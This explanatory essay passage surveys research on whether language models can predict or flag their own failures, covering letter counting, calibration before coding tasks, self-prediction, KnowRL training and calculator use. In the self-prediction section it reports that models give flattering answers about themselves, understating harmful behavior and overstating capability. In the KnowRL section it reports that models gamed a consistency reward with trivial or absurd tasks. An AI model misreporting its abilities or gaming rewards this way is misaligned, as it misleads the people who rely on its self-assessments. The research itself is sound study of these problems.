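Once an evaluator has confirmed a failure, the model itself could warn users about it. Anthropic tried this for counting. *System Prompts* is its public record of the instructions that its apps give Claude at the start of every conversation. In the November 22, 2024 version, Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it counts words and letters accurately only if it writes a number after each one. Claude was to do this for small counts and, for a large amount of text, to tell the user that it could only approximate the count unless it copied everything out.

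That instruction combines three kinds of flag:

- A *general statement* describes the model: "I miscount letters unless I number them."
- A *judgement about the input at hand* concerns one request: "This text is too long for me to count."
- A *switch* changes how the model works. It numbers the letters, or runs code.

A model can have one of these without the others. For example, it may say that it is bad at counting letters but then answer "two" without numbering the letters, or it may use a calculator for every long sum without saying why.

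### Why these failures are hard to notice from inside

A person can see that a sign is blurred, but a model gets no similar cue when it hasn't learned the letters in a token, because the token number is the same either way. Attention gives no obvious cue either, because a head's output doesn't mark which tokens received almost no weight. Repeating the question may not expose the error if the model gives a fixed answer, like the constant 1 in Datta and colleagues' test.

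Probes can predict many errors from a model's internal vectors, so some trace of the trouble may still exist there. But the model would have to use that trace when it describes itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this kind of access by adding the vector for a concept, such as text in capitals, to a model's internal vectors and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. The models therefore have some access, but it is too unreliable to serve as a warning system, and a missing letter is probably harder to notice than an added concept.

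Lindsey also distinguishes an accurate self-description from a grounded one, which would change if the model's internal state changed. A model may correctly call itself a transformer because training taught it to, without inspecting anything. It could say "I miscount letters" for the same reason. Much of the training text about language models describes older ones, so the statement can also be out of date. Qwen3.6-27B, which gave the right length for all 400 strings in Larni and colleagues' test, would be wrong to say it cannot count the characters in a word.

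### Confidence before a coding task

In-advance confidence is the chance of success that a model estimates before it tries a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured it on 1,140 short Python tasks. They told each model not to solve the task, warned it that a failure would be very costly, and asked for its chance of success as a percentage. In a separate run, they had the model try the task. They switched reasoning off because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

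Every model was overconfident, meaning that its average estimate of its chance of success was above its actual success rate. Most still ranked tasks better than chance, as measured by AUROC. A model that gives 95% to every task it can do and 90% to every task it can't do ranks them perfectly, even though its 90% estimates are far too high. Newer and larger models were not generally less overconfident or better at ranking, although Claude models improved at both.

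The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine work contracts in a row, could accept or decline each one, and earned $1 for correct code or lost $1 for incorrect code. It learned the result before the next offer. Half of the tasks were ones the model could solve, so

expected profit per contract = ½ · (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

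A model that accepts everything earns ½ · (1 − 1) = 0, and so does one that declines at random. Over 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its ranking of the tasks did not improve, but it became stricter about which ones to accept. Being stricter raises profits only if the ranking already contains some information. For example, a model that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the others earns 15 cents per contract offered.

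Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became more cautious, but every model remained somewhat overconfident. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the main problem was the estimates.

Two features of this experiment limit what it shows about blind spots. The models got immediate, reliable feedback, whereas a deployed model that miscounts letters usually gets none. For most models, the tasks came from 271 that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all had failed, so a model could do well using only general information about what is hard for language models, with no information about its own peculiarities.

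The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs that take many steps. Ten models estimated their chance of success after every tool call, with up to 70 calls per task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The ranking was significantly better after the work was finished than after the first step in only four of the ten model settings. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

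All three experiments concern code, and the newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since been superseded. The pattern does extend beyond code. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to sort groups of four exam questions by how difficult they would find them. It measured difficulty by whether a model answered correctly and how many tokens it used. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models with reasoning averaged 68.3% and those without it 68.7%.

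### Whether the prediction is about the model

A model could rank tasks fairly well using only general information about what is hard for language models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with 12 models and nine evaluations of behavior, from giving in to a user's pushback to answering exam questions. Each evaluation measures a rate for each of many conditions, such as exam subjects. The model predicts its own rates and is scored on the correlation between predicted and measured rates. It also answers the same question about "capable AI agents in general".

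The last column gives the results for Capability, which comes closest to predicting failures because it measures how well models do in different exam subjects.

| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Model about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Model about itself, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
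| Model about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general, and other models' self-predictions fit the tested model at least as well as its own did. The three frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was more flattering answers, with lower predicted rates of harmful behavior and higher predicted scores on Capability. This fits the overconfidence on coding tasks.

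For a blind spot that nearly all models share, a generic answer may be good enough. The warning "Language models miscount letters when they answer at once" was useful for most models in 2024, whichever model gave it. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation on Capability is specific to one model, so self-knowledge could add little. A generic answer is most likely to mislead when designs differ, as when one tokenizer groups digits from the left and another passes them to the model one at a time. Measuring a similar model would give a better forecast for a new model than asking the new model itself.

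### Training the flag

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models to predict their own behavior by fine-tuning them on records of it. On new categories of question, the correlation between Gemma-4-31B's predictions and its actual tendency to agree with statements rose from 0.76 to about 0.95. But the fine-tuning also changed the models' behavior. The change was small in Gemma and about five times as large in Llama-3.3-70B, so the tuned Llama's predictions partly described its behavior before fine-tuning. Self-prediction did not improve consistently across models on Capability or on the test of giving in to pushback.

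A different training set taught models to predict a property of their own reply to a single prompt. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, against 43.2% for always giving the most common answer, but its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly improved (from a correlation of 0.18 to 0.19). Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that the vectors for one prompt already contain information about the coming reply, which training can teach the model to use in its answer, whereas no single pass contains the model's average behavior over many prompts. If they are right, a developer who wants warnings about particular requests should train the model to make predictions about individual requests.

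*KnowRL* trains models to tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones without any outside labels. In each round, Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, had a model invent 50 to 60 tasks that it considered feasible or infeasible. The model then judged each task eight times, and the reward for task *x* was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority:

r(x) = (number of judgements that match the majority) / 8

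After 30 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's later judgements matched its original labels 43.0% of the time, up from 33.6%. Qwen-2.5-7B's agreement rose from 39.2% to 48.3%. On SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, F1 scores rose from 56.1% to 63.1% for Llama and from 62.2% to 68.3% for Qwen. The 28% and 12% gains in the paper's summary are Llama's improvements relative to its starting scores, equal to 9.4 and 7.0 points.

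These gains are real but start from a low level. Half the questions in the SelfAware sample were unanswerable. If F1 was computed for only one class, as it usually is, a model that put every question in that class would score 66.7%, more than the trained Llama and only slightly less than the trained Qwen.

The reward is a more serious problem for structural blind spots, because it measures whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are correct. If a model answers all eight times that it can count the letters in a long word, it gets the full reward even if it always miscounts. Kale and Dhami also found that models earned easy rewards by generating trivial or absurdly hard tasks, and added filters to remove these. One filter dropped tasks about images and video, because the models already identified themselves as text-only quite reliably. So training can teach a model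 to state a general fact about its design, at least when the limit is simple and permanent. *KnowRL* does not test counting, copying or long inputs.

Abstention training teaches a model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong, and usually compares its answers with the correct ones. In R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, the developer finds the training questions that the model gets wrong, then fine-tunes it to express uncertainty on those and confidence on the rest. Zhang's team reported that the skill carried over to question sets outside the training data. The questions mostly tested knowledge, though, and a missing fact may leave a clearer signal than missing information about letters. To apply the method to a structural blind spot, a developer could generate thousands of letter-counting or long copying tasks and mark the answers automatically. With those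 examples, it might be just as easy to train the model to do the task properly, as the spelling exercises for Bolmo did.

### Learning when to use a tool

Calling a tool can correct a model's answer as well as flag it. Toolformer (Schick et al., 2023), an early example, learned from ordinary text when to call a tool. It inserted possible tool calls into the text, kept those whose results made the following words easier for the model to predict, and trained the model on the text with these calls. Each call is therefore selected because it helps that particular model.

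Many later benchmarks use one fixed label per task instead. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), for example, sorts tasks into those that require a tool, those the model can answer from its own knowledge, and mixtures of the two. But a sum that is easy for one model may be too hard for another. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), Cheng, Fan and colleagues therefore ran each of four small models ten times on 4,000 arithmetic problems without a calculator. They counted the calculator as necessary for a model on any problem it got wrong at least once. Then they made the calculator available. The rates in this table are calculated from their counts.

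| Model | Calls when the calculator was necessary | Calls when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% |

Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator slightly more often on problems it could solve without one than on problems it couldn't. Qwen3-8B called the calculator for most of its risky problems, but also for nearly half of the safe ones.

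Cheng and colleagues trained probes to predict from the models' vectors whether the calculator was necessary and whether the model would call it. In most mismatches, the vectors indicated a need for the calculator, but the model did not act on it. The researchers call this a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong a word for a signal that only a probe has read, but the result suggests that better use of existing signals could help.

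*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such a signal directly. Its benchmark includes large-number arithmetic and long procedures that a model must trace step by step, both close to the structural failures in question. A probe trained on 900 examples predicted whether a model needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Software then started the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", which the model continued. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

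Prompt instructions were a less precise way to control tool use. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. When the prompt said that tools were expensive, Qwen3-4B made fewer calls on both easy and hard tasks. For each one-call reduction in the average number of calls per task, accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy under the same instruction, so the instruction's effect has to be measured for each model.

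### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published study seems to have tested whether models can forecast their own letter-counting errors, and the studies of self-prediction described above do not cover long copying or long contexts either. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence. It tested how models choose between answering in text and writing code. Two of its 14 tasks involve known weaknesses: one is about the letters in words, and the other is about multiplying large numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

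| Method | GPT-4o, letters | GPT-4o, multiplication | GPT-4o-mini, letters | GPT-4o-mini, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to answer in text | 71 | 38 | 78 | 26 |
| Instructed to answer in code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Code tool available, model chooses | 89 | 84 | 87 | 100 |
| Model rates its confidence in text and in code, then uses the better one | 93 | 91 | 51 | 42 |

Telling the model to use code gave perfect accuracy on both tasks, and letting it choose was usually worse. In multiplication, GPT-4o answered small problems correctly in text and used code for very large ones, but it made mistakes on medium-sized problems because it often answered in text when it should have used code. Asking for explicit confidence ratings helped GPT-4o a little but made GPT-4o-mini much worse, evidently because it rated its text answers too highly, much as GPT-4 underestimated the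 difficulty of McCoy and colleagues' questions.

These models are two years old, and the choice between text and code only indirectly measures a model's confidence before it attempts a task. A direct test would be easy to run with the matched pairs used to test forecasts. For example, the evaluator could ask the model how confident it is about each of two passages of equal length, one of which repeats long phrases, and check whether its confidence falls where its accuracy does. Asking another model to make the same predictions would show whether the answers contain anything specific to the model being tested.

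### Instructions written by developers

Anthropic's counting instruction shows how quickly a developer can add a flag by hand, and how soon it can disappear. The instruction was missing from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt of September 9, 2024, but appeared in the November version. The wording changed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which, according to *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), was to think step by step and number each word, letter or character before answering.

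The May 2025 prompt for Claude 4 no longer had the instruction. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, describes such lines as hot-fixes that a company removes once it has trained the next model to behave differently. Claude 4 still answered the strawberry question correctly, so Breunig infers that Anthropic had trained it to count step by step. That seems likely, but one correct answer to the best-known letter-counting question is weak evidence about counting in general.

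Such an instruction also covers only some users. Anthropic notes that updates to these prompts do not apply to its API, so a company that built a product on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to write its own warning.

### A rule outside the model

Engineers can write a rule in ordinary software that recognizes risky inputs and sends them to a tool, instead of relying on the model to recognize them. GlitchPatch, for example, looks up known glitch tokens and replaces them. Another rule could send every sum of long numbers to a calculator.

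| | Self-flagging | External rule |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Often many; Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 45% of the sums it could do | Few if the risky inputs have a clear form, more if the rule has to guess from the wording |
| Upkeep | New training or new tests for each model, because training the flag can change the behavior | New tests and possibly new entries for each model; old entries may cause needless calls |
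| Unforeseen failures | Possible in principle, though nobody has shown it for structural failures | None, except by accident |

Rules work best when they identify a task rather than a tokenizer property. A rule for letter counting could check for repeated letters, the better predictor in Uzan and Pinter's test. But software that has counted the letters already has the answer, so it might as well handle every letter-counting question. It is harder to recognize a counting task hidden inside another request, such as one for a slogan of exactly 40 characters.

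Sending a task to code can also make the answer worse. In the Game of 24, where the player combines given numbers to make 24, GPT-4o was right 23% of the time when Chen and colleagues told it to use text and 5% when they told it to use code. Its programs often tried a few guesses instead of searching all combinations. An engineer should therefore test each rule with the tool attached.

The choice between the two approaches also depends on what errors cost. Suppose a company handles 10,000 requests a day with a small model, under these invented conditions:

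- 1,000 requests need exact counts or long sums, and the model alone gets 400 of them wrong. It gets another 50 requests wrong in ways that nobody foresaw.
- A tool call costs 1 cent and always corrects the answer. An error that reaches the user costs $1.
- The rule catches 95% of the 1,000 risky requests and wrongly picks out 1% of the others. Maintaining it costs $40 a day.
- The model flags 76% of the requests it would get wrong and 45% of the rest, the rates for Qwen3-8B with a calculator.

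| Method | Tool calls | Errors left | Upkeep | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 450 | $0 | $450 |
| Self-flagging | 4,640 | 108 | $0 | $154 |
| Rule | 1,040 | 70 | $40 | $120 |
| Rule, then self-flagging for the rest | 5,094 | 17 | $40 | $108 |

The rule is cheaper than self-flagging here because most errors are of a known kind. If the model made more than about 95 unforeseen errors a day instead of 50, self-flagging alone would be cheaper than the rule alone. This assumes the model flags unforeseen errors as reliably as it flags difficult sums, which is generous. With the rates for Llama-3.1-8B, self-flagging would cost about $348. If an error cost only 10 cents, doing nothing would be cheapest, at $45 a day.

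Using both the rule and the model's flags is cheapest in the example, and the flags could also help engineers find new entries for the rule. But only about one in 76 of the requests the model flags after the rule has run would be a real error. The engineers could have the model also answer these requests without the tool, and read only those where the two answers differ.
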